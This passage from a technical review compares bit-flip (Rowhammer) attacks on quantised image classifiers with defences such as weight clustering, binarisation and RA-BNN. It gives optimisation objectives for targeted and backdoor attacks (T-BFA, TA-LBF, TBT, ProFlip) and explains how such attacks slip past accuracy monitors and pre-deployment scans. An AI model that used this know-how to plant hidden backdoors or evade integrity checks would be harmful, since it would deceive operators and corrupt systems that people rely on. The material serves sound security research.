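Against clustered versions of ResNet-20, the ordinary search needed 38.7 flips on average and ZeBRA needed 22.4. Against the unprotected network, ZeBRA averaged between 10 and 14 flips, depending on the bit width. Clustering seems to have roughly doubled the number of flips ZeBRA needed, though the comparison is inexact because the clustered averages cover several bit widths and penalty strengths. Even with clustering, ZeBRA used less than half of the 50-flip budget on average.

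*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports that training a ResNet-32 with the clustering penalty did not protect it against a loss of accuracy. This result and the previous one fit the view that clustering makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

### Weight reconstruction and bounded activations

Other defences try to limit the damage when a weight jumps. Wang and colleagues describe weight reconstruction, a method from 2020, as spreading the change in a few weights over many. For instance, spreading a jump of 128 steps evenly over 16 weights would move each by only eight. The total change is still 128 steps, so any benefit arises because the 16 weights multiply different inputs and their small errors can partly cancel out.

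*DNN-Defender* (2023), which proposes a hardware defence, groups this method with software defences that need a lot of computation for training or make the model perform worse.

Zhan and colleagues changed the activation function instead, the simple rule that a network applies to each sum before passing it on. The most common rule is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. It has no upper limit, so one oversized weight can produce an oversized activation, which the next layer then multiplies and passes on. The simplest way to prevent this is a ceiling $c$:

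$$f(x)=\min\big(\max(0,x),\,c\big)$$

The defender would set $c$ near the largest value that the intact network normally produces.

ZeBRA destroyed MobileNetV2's accuracy with fewer than two flips on average. Park and colleagues trace this to the model's depthwise layers, in which each filter handles a single channel (one of the feature maps that a layer produces). One bad weight there fills a whole channel with large values, and the next layer mixes that channel into all its outputs. A ceiling would limit how large those values get.

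The ceiling $c$ has no effect when a flip makes a weight strongly negative and ReLU outputs zero where there used to be a useful signal. It also has no effect on errors that stay below $c$.

Wang and colleagues judge both methods less effective than binarisation, and didn't include either in their own comparison.

### Binarisation

He and colleagues' stronger remedy, binarising the weights, removes the jump altogether. Each weight is either −1 or +1, usually multiplied by a scale that many weights share. Rounding an ordinary model to two values after training would ruin it, so the network has to learn with binary weights from the start. Training usually keeps a precise copy of each weight, computes the network's answer using only the signs of these copies, and adjusts the copies according to the error. The deployed model contains the signs but not the precise copies.

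When weights are binary, a flip can only reverse a weight's sign. An attacker has no top bit to target and no near-zero weight to inflate. Clustering makes large jumps less likely, while binarisation rules them out in every layer that uses it. elliothe's instructions warn against combining the two, which makes sense because binary weights already form two perfect clusters.

He and colleagues report in their abstract that an attacker needed 19.3 times as many flips to bring ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. They present binarisation and clustering together there and don't attribute either figure to one method, but Park and colleagues' results make it unlikely that clustering accounts for such large factors. Wang and colleagues cite the same work for a range of 40 to 300 times, which includes neither figure.

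No single factor should be quoted for the method, because the increase depends heavily on the network, as the gap between 19 and 480 shows. In the 2019 tests, 10 flips were enough to defeat the unprotected ResNet-20, and Yao and colleagues' attack needed 21. Multiplying those counts by the lower factor, 19.3, would give roughly 200 to 400 flips, far above a budget of 50.

An attacker with a better search method might need fewer flips. Using T-BFA, Rakin and colleagues cut accuracy to 10% with about a seventh as many flips by pushing all inputs towards one class. ZeBRA also roughly halved the average count on unprotected CIFAR-10 networks. A 19-fold increase under the ordinary search is still a large margin, but we shouldn't treat it as a lower bound.

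Part of the benefit comes from shrinking the model. *Don't Knock!* points out that Rowhammer attackers who can flip only one bit per memory page can never make more flips than the model has pages. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which fill about 66 pages of 4 kilobytes at 8 bits each but only nine pages at one bit each. Such an attacker can then make at most nine flips, which rules out an attack that needs 200.

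That protection depends on the size of the network. A fully binarised ResNet-18 would still occupy around 355 pages, which is enough for a serious attack. The protection also depends on the software packing eight weights into each byte, and on the attacker being unable to place several flips in one page.

### RA-BNN: binary activations and a wider network

RA-BNN, short for "robust and accurate binary neural network", also makes the activations binary. For example, a filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch in 64 channels adds up 576 products, each −1 or +1, and outputs only whether the total is above or below a threshold. Flipping one weight changes the total by two, so the output can change only if the total was already within two of the threshold. With ordinary activations, the small error would have reached the next layer.

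The drawback is that the network loses a lot of information at every layer, which lowers its accuracy. RA-BNN compensates by adding channels where they help most. Training starts with candidate channels, each with an on/off switch, and determines which switches stay on. Gradient-based training can't adjust a switch with only two positions, so the method approximates it with a smooth, slightly random function called Gumbel-Sigmoid.

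The wider network also helps because the same damage has to spread over more channels. Earlier work found that larger networks take more flips to destroy.

The abstract of the RA-BNN paper reports an improvement in resistance of up to 100 times on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 5,000 flips, a hundred times the 50-flip budget, reduced a baseline binary network's accuracy from 51.9% to 4.3%. The same number of flips reduced RA-BNN's accuracy from 60.9% to 37.1%, about three fifths of its original level.

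The abstract implies that the baseline also used binary activations but isn't explicit. If it did, most of the difference must come from the added channels. Even the baseline took thousands of flips to destroy, so against an attacker limited to 50 flips, RA-BNN's ninefold advantage in accuracy after 5,000 flips matters less than the nine percentage points of accuracy it recovered without an attack.

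Growing the network loses some of the size advantage, because more channels mean more weights, which take up more memory pages. An attacker limited to one flip per page can then flip more bits.

### Which layers are actually binary?

Designers of binary networks often keep the first and last layers at higher precision. The first layer processes raw pixels and the last produces the class scores, so coarse weights are especially harmful in these layers. Keeping the first layer at higher precision also takes almost no extra memory. In ResNet-18, it has 9,408 of the more than 11 million weights.

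This exception could matter a lot for security, though. An 8-bit layer in an otherwise binary network still has the same weakness, and an attacker who knows the model will search that layer.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that the early layers of image classifiers are the most fragile. Their attack on floating-point models uses no images and doesn't run the network. It reverses the signs of the largest weights in the first few layers, with at most one flip per filter, because a second flip in the same filter can partly cancel the first. In ShuffleNetV2, another small image classifier, one flip in the first two layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while five flips in the last five layers removed about 1%.

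Reversing the sign of a weight that is already large does a different kind of damage from the jump that clustering discourages. A binary weight's sign can also be reversed, but the weight can't be unusually large compared with its neighbours unless its filter has a bigger scale. Galil and colleagues nevertheless list binarisation among the defences that their attack gets past. The attack may have worked because the first layer of the model kept its higher precision, which would leave weights of different sizes to rank.

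The available descriptions of He and colleagues' method don't specify whether the first and last layers are binary. Wang and colleagues write that it converts "a part of the model parameters" to binary form, but don't name the part in that passage. elliothe's instructions tell the user to define a binarised ResNet-20 but don't list which of its layers should be binary. The abstract for RA-BNN calls the network a "complete" binary one because both its weights and its activations are binary. "Complete" here refers to the kinds of value that are binary, so the term could apply even if the first or last layer were an exception.

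The other methods (the clustering penalty, weight reconstruction and bounded activations) don't binarise any part of the model. The clustering penalty applies to every layer, including the first and last, but the weights remain multi-bit integers.

Two networks called "binarised" may differ in their first and last layers, which are the ones an attacker cares about, so anyone relying on a published flip count should check those layers in the model it came from.

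### The cost in accuracy and training

Wang and colleagues compared binarisation and RA-BNN with unprotected models on four image datasets. They were testing competitors to their own defence, but they used the same networks and data throughout, so their comparison is more useful than figures from separate papers.

| Dataset | Network | Unprotected accuracy (%) | Points lost with binarisation | Points lost with RA-BNN |
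|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.79 | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.61 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 66.13 | 4.38 | 2.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 72.85 | 4.14 | 2.08 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-32 | 74.80 | 4.09 | 3.85 |
| STL-10 | VGG-16 | 79.51 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-32 | 54.58 | 11.16 | 6.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 60.51 | 4.18 | 4.07 |

RA-BNN lost less accuracy than plain binarisation in all eight cases, although sometimes only slightly less. It also restricts the activations, but its extra channels more than made up for that. VGG-16 lost less accuracy than the much smaller ResNet-32 on every dataset, as one would expect if a bigger network has more capacity to spare.

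Binarisation reduces accuracy most for ResNet-32 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy falls by 11 points from 55%, so the binarised network gets about a fifth fewer pictures right, even if nobody attacks it. On CIFAR-10 the loss is one or two points, which many operators would accept. Results on small datasets with ten classes may therefore understate how much accuracy binarisation would lose on a harder task.

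Retraining may be the bigger obstacle. A binarised network has to be trained from scratch, which Wang and colleagues consider too demanding for large datasets and impossible for a defender without the training data, such as anyone who downloads a finished model and deploys it. Clustering also adds a penalty to the training loss, and elliothe's instructions apply it by training the model with that penalty enabled. A company that trains its own small classifier can do either kind of training fairly easily.

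### What the flip counts measure

These flip counts all measure how many flips it takes to lower accuracy over a whole test set, which for CIFAR-10 has 10,000 pictures. An attacker who makes the network misclassify one more picture lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, far too little to count as a success in experiments where accuracy must fall to about 10%. A network that needs 400 flips to fall that far could still misclassify a particular picture after five.

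In a network with binary activations, a bit flip that shifts a neuron's total by two changes the neuron's output only for the few inputs that had already put the total next to the threshold. An untargeted attacker gains little from changing the network's answers on so few inputs, but a targeted attacker may need to change only one answer.

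## Why are targeted attacks harder to counter?

Rakin and colleagues, who designed T-BFA, consider targeted attacks a greater threat than untargeted ones because the attacker controls the outcome and can hide it.

An attack can be hard to counter because it is hard to detect, needs few bit flips, or is easy to carry out on a real machine. Published results give good evidence that targeted attacks can be hard to detect. The number of flips they need depends on the attack and the network, and an attack that needs few flips in theory can still be impractical in real memory.

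### T-BFA: redirecting a class

T-BFA keeps the progressive bit search of the untargeted attack but changes the loss, and it looks for flips that lower the loss instead of raising it. The simplest version pushes every input into one class $q$:

$$\min_{B}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;B),t_q\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the attacker's sample of pictures, and $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network gives class $q$ a high probability. A narrower version takes the average over pictures of a single source class $p$ and ignores what happens to the rest. The stealthy version adds a term for the rest:

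$$\min_{B}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;B),t_q\big)\,\mathbf{1}_{x\in X_p}+\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;B),t\big)\,\mathbf{1}_{x\notin X_p}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is the picture's true class. The attacker looks for flips that make the network classify pictures of class $p$ as class $q$ while it still classifies pictures of other classes correctly.

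On ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues tested only the hen-to-goose attack and averaged three runs. The attack success rate was 98.7% or higher throughout.

| Network (8-bit) | Intact accuracy (%) | Flips, other classes ignored | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Flips, other classes preserved | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 59.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5 | 9.3 | 23.7 | 40.3 | 58.3 |
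| MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 45.3 | 34.0 |

Trying to preserve the other classes took 1.6 to 4.3 times as many flips, and accuracy still fell by 10 to 38 points. Without the extra term, the hen attack on MobileNetV2 was practically untargeted. The number of flips also varied a lot between runs. For ResNet-18, the stealthy attack took an average of 27.3 flips, with a standard deviation of 16.7.

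### TA-LBF: redirecting one picture

*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* describes TA-LBF, which changes the answer for one chosen picture. It works on the last layer, where the network computes a score for each class $c$:

$$z_c=\sum_j w_{c,j}\,g_j$$

The $g_j$ are the features that the earlier layers have extracted from the picture, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. To move the picture from its true class $s$ to a target class $t$, the attacker changes only the weights behind those two scores, and minimises

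$$\mathcal{L}_1=\max(m-z_t+\delta,\,0)+\max(z_s-m+\delta,\,0)$$

where $m$ is the highest score that the intact network gives to any class other than $s$, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero once the target's score is at least $\delta$ above $m$ and the true class's score is at least $\delta$ below it. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_2$, measures errors on a small set of other pictures (512 for ImageNet). The complete problem is

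$$\min_{\hat b}\;\mathcal{L}_1(\hat b)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2(\hat b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat b\in\{0,1\}^n,\;\|b-\hat b\|_2^2\le k$$

$b$ and $\hat b$ are the bits before and after the attack. The squared distance between two bit strings is the number of positions where they differ, so $k$ is the maximum number of flips. A larger $\lambda$ preserves more accuracy but lowers the attack's success rate.

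This is a binary integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns can only be 0 or 1. Gradient methods need unknowns that can change gradually, so the attack replaces the zero-or-one rule with two smoother ones. Every unknown must lie between 0 and 1, which confines the solution to a cube, and the solution must also lie on the sphere that passes through all the cube's corners. Only the corners satisfy both rules, and at a corner every unknown is 0 or 1. The attack can therefore consider all the flips together, whereas progressive bit search commits to one at a time. (The method has no guarantee of finding the best set either, although it converged well in practice.)

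TA-LBF succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet pictures in a test against an 8-bit ResNet-18, with an average of 7.4 bit flips. Accuracy on other pictures fell from 69.50% to 69.41%. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 5.6 flips against a smaller ResNet, but accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.2%. The larger drop may be because the attack alters the weights of two classes, and CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes while ImageNet has 1,000.

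### TBT, ProFlip and attacks with a trigger

To plant a backdoor, Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, build the trigger first. TBT, short for Targeted Bit Trojan, uses gradients to find the features with the most influence on the target class's score. It then adjusts the pixels of a small patch $\hat x$ until those features become large:

$$\min_{\hat x}\;\big\|g(\hat x)-t_a\big\|^2$$

where $t_a$ is a list of tens. With the patch fixed, it adjusts the last-layer weights that connect those features to the target class:

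$$\min_{W}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;W),t\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(f(x';W),t^*\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the picture with the patch, and $t^*$ is the attacker's chosen class. The flips are the bits that differ between the old and new weights. TBT limits how many weights change but not how many bits, and changing one weight can take several flips.

An attacker needs more flips to preserve more of the network's accuracy. An intact ResNet-18 scored 91.9% on CIFAR-10. Changing 24 of its weights took 84 flips and achieved a 92% attack success rate, but accuracy fell to 82.3%. Changing 97 weights took 413 flips and achieved a 93% success rate, with accuracy at 89.1%. The paper's abstract reports the 84 flips without mentioning the nearly ten-point drop in accuracy.

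ProFlip (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) also combines a trigger with bit flips but can choose weights in any layer. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) says that ProFlip reduces the number of flips by searching for the parameters that contribute most to the backdoor. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProFlip needs 12 flips on CIFAR-10. It attributes this figure to a ResNet-20, but it also attributes TBT's 84 flips to a ResNet-20 when they came from a ResNet-18, so it's unclear which network the 12 refers to.

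*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended TA-LBF to attacks that use a trigger. It chooses the bit flips and the trigger together, so that each suits the other. Against an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time with an average of 3.4 flips, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.05 percentage points.

### What an accuracy monitor can see

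An operator who regularly measures accuracy on labelled pictures would notice an untargeted attack and could reload the model. Targeted attacks that try to stay hidden therefore include a loss term for accuracy on other inputs.

When a model with accuracy near 70% is tested on 1,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, the choice of pictures alone gives the measured accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 0.09-point loss under TA-LBF would be too small to detect in such a test. Even on the full set of 50,000 test pictures, that loss amounts to only 45 more wrong answers.

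T-BFA is much easier to detect. The ten-point drop on ResNet-18 is far larger than random variation, and an operator with a few labelled images of hens would notice that the network no longer recognised any of them. The published accuracies for CIFAR-10 also make the attack look harder to detect than it is, because Rakin and colleagues leave out the source class, expecting all its images to be misclassified. Their best result for ResNet-20 is 88.3% on the other nine classes, down from 91.9% for the intact network. Including the source class would give about 79.5% overall.

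Targeted attacks sometimes fail to stay hidden. An attack using the stealthy loss on a 4-bit ResNet-20 reduced its accuracy from 91.3% to 12.8%. TBT lowered the accuracy of a VGG-16 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 99.6% to 73.9%. The loss function is designed to preserve accuracy, but the network may not have enough spare capacity to do so. Rakin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their tests, in which larger networks usually kept more of their accuracy.

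An operator could build a more sensitive monitor by saving the network's exact scores for a few pictures and checking later scores against them. TA-LBF changes the weights behind two of the scores, so those scores would shift slightly for almost any picture, even if the answer stayed the same. But the operator would have to protect the saved scores and the comparison from the attacker, so this is another form of integrity checking.

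### Do narrower goals take fewer flips?

Bai and colleagues call misclassifying one sample the minimal malicious requirement, so they expect it to take few flips. The attacker has to close the gap between two scores for one set of features, rather than change the network's answers for thousands of images.

ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, trained on ImageNet, is the best model for testing this because several groups have attacked it. The untargeted search of 2019 needed 13 bit flips.

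| Attack | What it changes | Average flips | Success rate (%) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | Every picture, to one class | 32.6 | 99.8 | 69.0 |
| T-BFA | One class, others ignored | 16.7 | 100 | 37.1 |
| T-BFA | One class, others preserved | 27.3 | 100 | 9.8 |
| TA-LBF | One picture | 7.4 | 100 | 0.09 |
| Trigger attack by Bai and colleagues | Any picture with the trigger | 3.4 | 95.6 | 0.05 |
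| TBT, as tested alongside TA-LBF | One picture | 577 | 99.9 | 0.3 |

The single-picture attack still needs about half as many flips as the untargeted one, and redirecting a class takes more flips than ruining the network. The attack that needs the fewest flips is one of the broadest, since its trigger works on nearly any picture.

An attacker who uses a trigger needs fewer bit flips because they also control part of the input. Roy and colleagues added their trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture, to inputs for a ResNet-20 with intact weights. The network still gave the attacker's chosen answer for 62% of the pictures with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. Flipping bits raised these rates to 95% and 90%, so the patch alone accounted for more than half of the attack's success. Even if a defence protected every weight perfectly, the attack would still succeed on 62%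 or 49% of the pictures in this test.

The flip counts don't support a general rule that targeted attacks need fewer flips than untargeted ones. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, T-BFA needed only one or two flips to redirect one class to another for most pairs, without regard to the effect on other classes, and 4 to 7 to send every picture to one class. The untargeted search took 28 flips on the same network. But on ImageNet, sending every picture to one class took 32.6 flips, while ruining the network took 13. The ImageNet comparison is rough because the two experiments had different stopping rules.

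TBT's high flip counts also need careful interpretation. In a comparison on ResNet-20 by Rakin and colleagues, TBT took 199 flips and the stealthy T-BFA took 12.2. But TBT controls any picture with a trigger, while the stealthy T-BFA controls a single class. The T-BFA figure also comes with an accuracy of 88.3%, the highest they report for any pair of classes. TBT's count reflects its method, which never tries to limit the number of bits, more than it reflects backdoors in general. ProFlip and the trigger attack by Bai and colleagues needed far fewer flips.

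Targeted attacks need more flips against wide networks. TA-LBF needed 69.9 flips on average to change a single answer from an 8-bit VGG network on ImageNet, more than the 50-flip budget that Wang and colleagues use in *Aegis*. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* gives the network's width as one reason. When more features feed into each score, a single weight usually affects the score less.

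Even the ranking of the attacks can change between papers. In that paper's CIFAR-10 tests on an 8-bit ResNet, T-BFA took an average of 9.9 flips and TA-LBF took 5.6. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, reran both on an 8-bit ResNet-18 and got averages of 38.3 for T-BFA and 73.2 for TA-LBF. The networks differed, but both papers adjusted T-BFA to attack single pictures. One published average is therefore not a reliable guide to how many flips an attack takes.

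### The direct route through the last layer

Weights in the early layers affect every class through many later calculations that an attacker cannot easily predict. Changing a last-layer weight $w_{t,j}$ changes only the score of class $t$, in proportion to the feature $g_j$.

Suppose a picture's true class leads the target class by 5 points, the relevant features each have the value 2, and a quantisation step is 0.004. Flipping the top bit of a negative weight from 1 to 0 raises the weight by 128 steps, or about 0.5, which raises the target's score by about 1. Five such flips would close the gap without changing any other class's score. The attacker can also look for features that are strong in this picture and weak in most others, so that few other pictures change class.

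Targeted attacks concentrate their flips in the last layer. When Rakin and colleagues tested the stealthy attack on CIFAR-10, every bit it chose was in the last layer, for both ResNet-20 and VGG-11. When the goal was to have all images classified as one class, more than 90% of the chosen bits were still in that layer. TBT and TA-LBF are designed to flip bits only in the last layer.

That suggests an obvious defence, which is to protect the last layer. Rakin and colleagues tested this by forbidding flips there and running T-BFA again. All three versions still succeeded by attacking other layers, with fewer than 30 additional flips. They conclude that the protection helps only slightly. That seems a little harsh, since most of their stealthy attacks on CIFAR-10 took fewer than ten flips without it, and 20 or 30 more would triple or quadruple the number needed. They give only an upper limit,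 though, so the real increase could be much smaller. In either case, the total would probably stay within a budget of 50 flips.

### Flips made after the inspection

A company that downloads a model can scan it for backdoors before using it. One such scan, Neural Cleanse, looks for signs of a trigger that pushes inputs into one class. Rakin and colleagues point out that TBT avoids these scans because the attacker flips the bits after the company has inspected the model, which is still clean at that point. Repeating the scan continuously while the model runs would take a lot of computation.

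Reloading the model from disk removes the flips, but it can also destroy the evidence. As Roy and colleagues note, the altered weights exist only in memory. An auditor who loads a fresh copy will see a clean model. The auditor would have to examine the copy that is serving requests, and Roy and colleagues leave how well scans would work on a live model to future research.

An inspection before deployment misses any bits flipped afterwards, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. This matters more for targeted attacks because they may give the operator no reason to inspect the model again. If the attack targets a single picture, a scan has no trigger to find, and the defender would have to guess which picture the attacker chose.

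Dong and colleagues made the inspection problem worse with an attack that begins during training. The attacker prepares two models together, one to release and one to create later by flipping bits. The released model must classify everything correctly, including the chosen picture. The flipped model must misclassify that picture and get the rest right. If $b$ and $\hat b$ are the bits of the released and flipped models, the attacker minimises

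$$\mathcal{L}_b(b,\hat b)+\lambda_1\big(\mathcal{L}_m(\hat b)+\mathcal{L}_i(b)\big)+\lambda_2\,\|b-\hat b\|_2^2$$

The first term keeps both models accurate on ordinary pictures. $\mathcal{L}_m$ makes the flipped model give the wrong answer for the chosen picture, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ makes the released model give the right one. The last term counts the bits that differ between the two models.

The result is a released model in which the chosen picture lies very close to the boundary between two classes. Turning it into the malicious version took 1.17 bit flips on average for an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.02 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. In total, the flipped ResNet-18 still differed from the original, honestly trained model in 48 bits, but the attacker made nearly all of those changes before release, when altering a weight only requires editing a file.

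A backdoor scan called DF-TND flagged none of the 100 released models in each of eight combinations of dataset, network and bit width. This is a weak test of whether a defender could detect the attack, because the scan looks for backdoors and the released models contain none. But even with a scan designed for this attack, the defender still wouldn't know which picture to check.

Training the released model a little further on 128 ordinary pictures worked better. This shifted the class boundaries, so the attacker's prepared flips succeeded only 21% to 51% of the time, depending on the network and bit width. An attacker who could read the retrained weights and search again would still have an advantage. T-BFA needed an average of 5.1 flips against the retrained 8-bit ResNet-18, compared with 38.3 against the original.

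The attacker must control the training, as would an insider or a person who uploads a model for others to use. This is a stronger assumption than T-BFA, TBT or TA-LBF requires, but it is plausible when the victim downloads models from strangers.

### From chosen bits to real memory

All these flip counts are for an attacker who can flip exactly the intended bits. Dong and colleagues note that tools such as DeepHammer can flip only one bit in each 4-kilobyte page of memory, which would rule out most published attacks, including TBT.

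This restriction especially hinders attacks on the last layer. In ResNet-18, each class has 512 weights there, which take up 512 bytes at 8 bits each. TA-LBF changes the weights of two classes, so all its flips usually fall within two pages, or up to four if the weights straddle page boundaries. It makes seven flips on average, which is too many for a limit of one per page. Those seven can be harder to make than the 20 flips in Yao and colleagues' untargeted attack, which spread them over 20 different pages and worked on a real machine.

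T-BFA has also worked on real hardware when its search found bits that could be flipped in the test machine's memory. Rakin and colleagues redirected one CIFAR-10 class in VGG-11 with two flips. The success rate was 98.6%, and accuracy on the other classes was 80.6% afterwards.

Newer forms of Rowhammer can flip several bits in a page, but the memory determines which ones. Roy and colleagues tested three memory modules from different manufacturers and found flippable cells in 7% of the pages of one module, 37% of another and 61% of the third. With enough repetition, the same cells flipped each time. The attacker therefore gets a fixed pattern of flips for each page, which may include the desired bit and several unwanted ones.

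Unwanted flips can spoil an attack that looks very efficient on paper. OneFlip, from 2025, looks for a single bit that can give a 32-bit model a backdoor. When Roy and colleagues reproduced it on a ResNet-20, it worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the module with the most, the success rate was 66.7% and accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2%. (They used the same flip patterns for every method they compared, and a gentler form of Rowhammer might have suited OneFlip better.)

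The ROBBIN attack searches for a way to combine each memory module's fixed flip patterns into a backdoor, taking unwanted flips into account. Its success rate was close to 90% or higher on all three modules for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, and accuracy stayed above 83%. With 8-bit weights, the attack used 70 to 86 flips in ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 in VGG-16.

Those totals are well above 50, but they include every bit that happened to flip, while a flip budget counts bits the attacker chooses freely. ROBBIN uses far more flips than OneFlip and is more dependable. The researchers also assume the attacker has had time to study the particular memory module in advance, which is more plausible for a server that runs the same model for months than for a machine the attacker encounters once.

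Knowing which memory pages are vulnerable can also help a defender. When Roy and colleagues kept the weights of ResNet-20 out of those pages, accuracy returned to 91% and the attack's success rate fell to what the trigger achieves alone. But on the worst of the three memory modules, this would mean keeping the model out of 61% of the memory.

BridgeHammer extends ROBBIN to models running on a graphics processor that shares a chip and memory with the main processor, so a program on the main processor can corrupt weights that the graphics processor will use. Wang and colleagues tested three networks in 8-bit and 32-bit form on one Intel machine. The attack succeeded 88.9% of the time on average, using between 70 and 1,701 flips. Accuracy fell by between half a point for the 8-bit VGG-16 and 11 points for the 32-bit ResNet-50, and an accuracy monitor should catch the larger drop. The attacker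 must also be able to pause the victim's program at particular moments, which many systems would not allow.

They also tried an integrity check, which hashes all the weights just before the model starts answering requests and can detect the attack's flips. It took 2.4 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-50. The check runs only once, so it would miss later flips.

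## Does hardening a model against untargeted attacks expose it to targeted ones?

Wang and colleagues, who designed Aegis, also claim that hardening a model makes it more vulnerable to targeted attacks. Some of their own measurements support this and others contradict it. Two other groups found that hardening nearly always increased the number of bit flips a targeted attack needs, though often not by enough to make the attack impractical.

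### Success rates at 50 flips

Wang and colleagues trained three versions each of ResNet-32 and VGG-16 on four image datasets: an undefended network, a binarised one and an RA-BNN, which has binary activations as well as binary weights. They attacked every version with TBT, TA-LBF and ProFlip, allowing 50 bit flips per attack. TBT and ProFlip planted a backdoor with a trigger covering about a tenth of the picture. TA-LBF changes the classification of one picture at a time, and they tested it on 1,000 pictures from each dataset.

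The table gives the attack success rate in percent for the undefended, binarised and RA-BNN versions, in that order.

| Dataset and network | TBT | TA-LBF | ProFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 70.7 / 94.8 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96.9 / 99.4 / 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 71.1 / 90.4 / 82.9 | 57.6 / 100 / 100 | 88.2 / 78.6 / 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 95.8 / 99.8 / 25.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89.8 / 100 / 82.9 |
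| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 65.9 / 58.4 / 47.4 | 56.4 / 100 / 100 | 80.0 / 80.4 / 76.5 |
| STL-10, ResNet-32 | 100 / 72.5 / 29.4 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 77.4 / 52.4 / 91.2 |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | 64.1 / 99.7 / 88.0 | 81.4 / 99.7 / 98.7 | 87.2 / 96.0 / 90.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-32 | 100 / 63.3 / 31.4 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99.1 / 82.5 / 80.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 69.7 / 72.3 / 40.2 | 51.8 / 98.1 / 90.7 | 88.2 / 44.1 / 39.2 |

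Binarisation raised the attack success rate in 13 of the 24 cases and lowered it in seven. RA-BNN raised it in nine and lowered it in 11. In the other four cases, the rate was 100% before and after either defence.

Some of the 13 increases are tiny. For example, ProFlip's success against VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.0% to 80.4%. Wang and colleagues picked a new target class at random for each TBT and ProFlip experiment, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. Ignoring changes of less than three points leaves ten increases and seven decreases for binarisation.

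Across the eight networks, TBT's average success rate was 80% against undefended models, 81% against binarised ones and 52% against RA-BNN. ProFlip's average fell from 88% to 79% with either defence. Only TA-LBF became clearly more successful, rising from an average of 81% to nearly 100% with binarisation and 99% with RA-BNN.

The effect of binarisation also depends on the network. VGG-16 had nine increases and three decreases, while ResNet-32 had four increases, four decreases and all four ties.

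Some of the decreases are as large as any of the increases. Binarisation halved ProFlip's success against VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, and RA-BNN cut TBT's success against ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 from 95.8% to 25.5%. Wang and colleagues single out a case in which the attack's success rose, TBT against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They later leave binarisation out of their tests of adaptive attacks on the grounds that it "is proven to make the victim model even more vulnerable", but results this mixed don't prove that.

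### The clearest case and its baseline

The strongest evidence that hardening a model against untargeted attacks exposes it to targeted ones comes from the TA-LBF attack on VGG-16. The attack succeeded on 52% to 81% of pictures when the network was undefended, at least 98% when it was binarised, and at least 90% when it was an RA-BNN. The increase appears on all four datasets and is much too large to be noise.

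But the undefended figures are surprisingly low. In the original tests of TA-LBF, *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* reports success on all 1,000 pictures against an undefended 8-bit VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with an average of fewer than 15 flips. Wang and colleagues say they followed the same settings and allowed 50 flips, yet succeeded only 57.6% of the time. Another table in their paper gives 70.2% for what seems to be the same test. (That table covers attacks adapted to networks with extra exits. An undefended network has none, so the adapted attack should be identical to the ordinary one, and the other seven undefended figures do match.)

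Each group trained its own VGG-16, which may explain part of the gap. But if an attacker really can redirect any picture in an undefended VGG-16 with 15 flips, binarisation could not have made targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 more successful. The low baselines are more believable on harder datasets. TA-LBF needed about 70 flips on average against VGG-16 on ImageNet, so a budget of 50 could well fail about half the time on Tiny-ImageNet.

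The four ties, all for TA-LBF against ResNet-32, have the opposite problem. A success rate at a fixed budget can't show that an attack needs more flips if the number needed is still within the budget. TA-LBF needs about six flips to redirect a CIFAR-10 picture in an undefended ResNet-20, a smaller version of ResNet-32. If binarisation raised that to 40, an attacker with 50 flips would still succeed every time, and the table would still show 100%.

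### From 206 flips to 50

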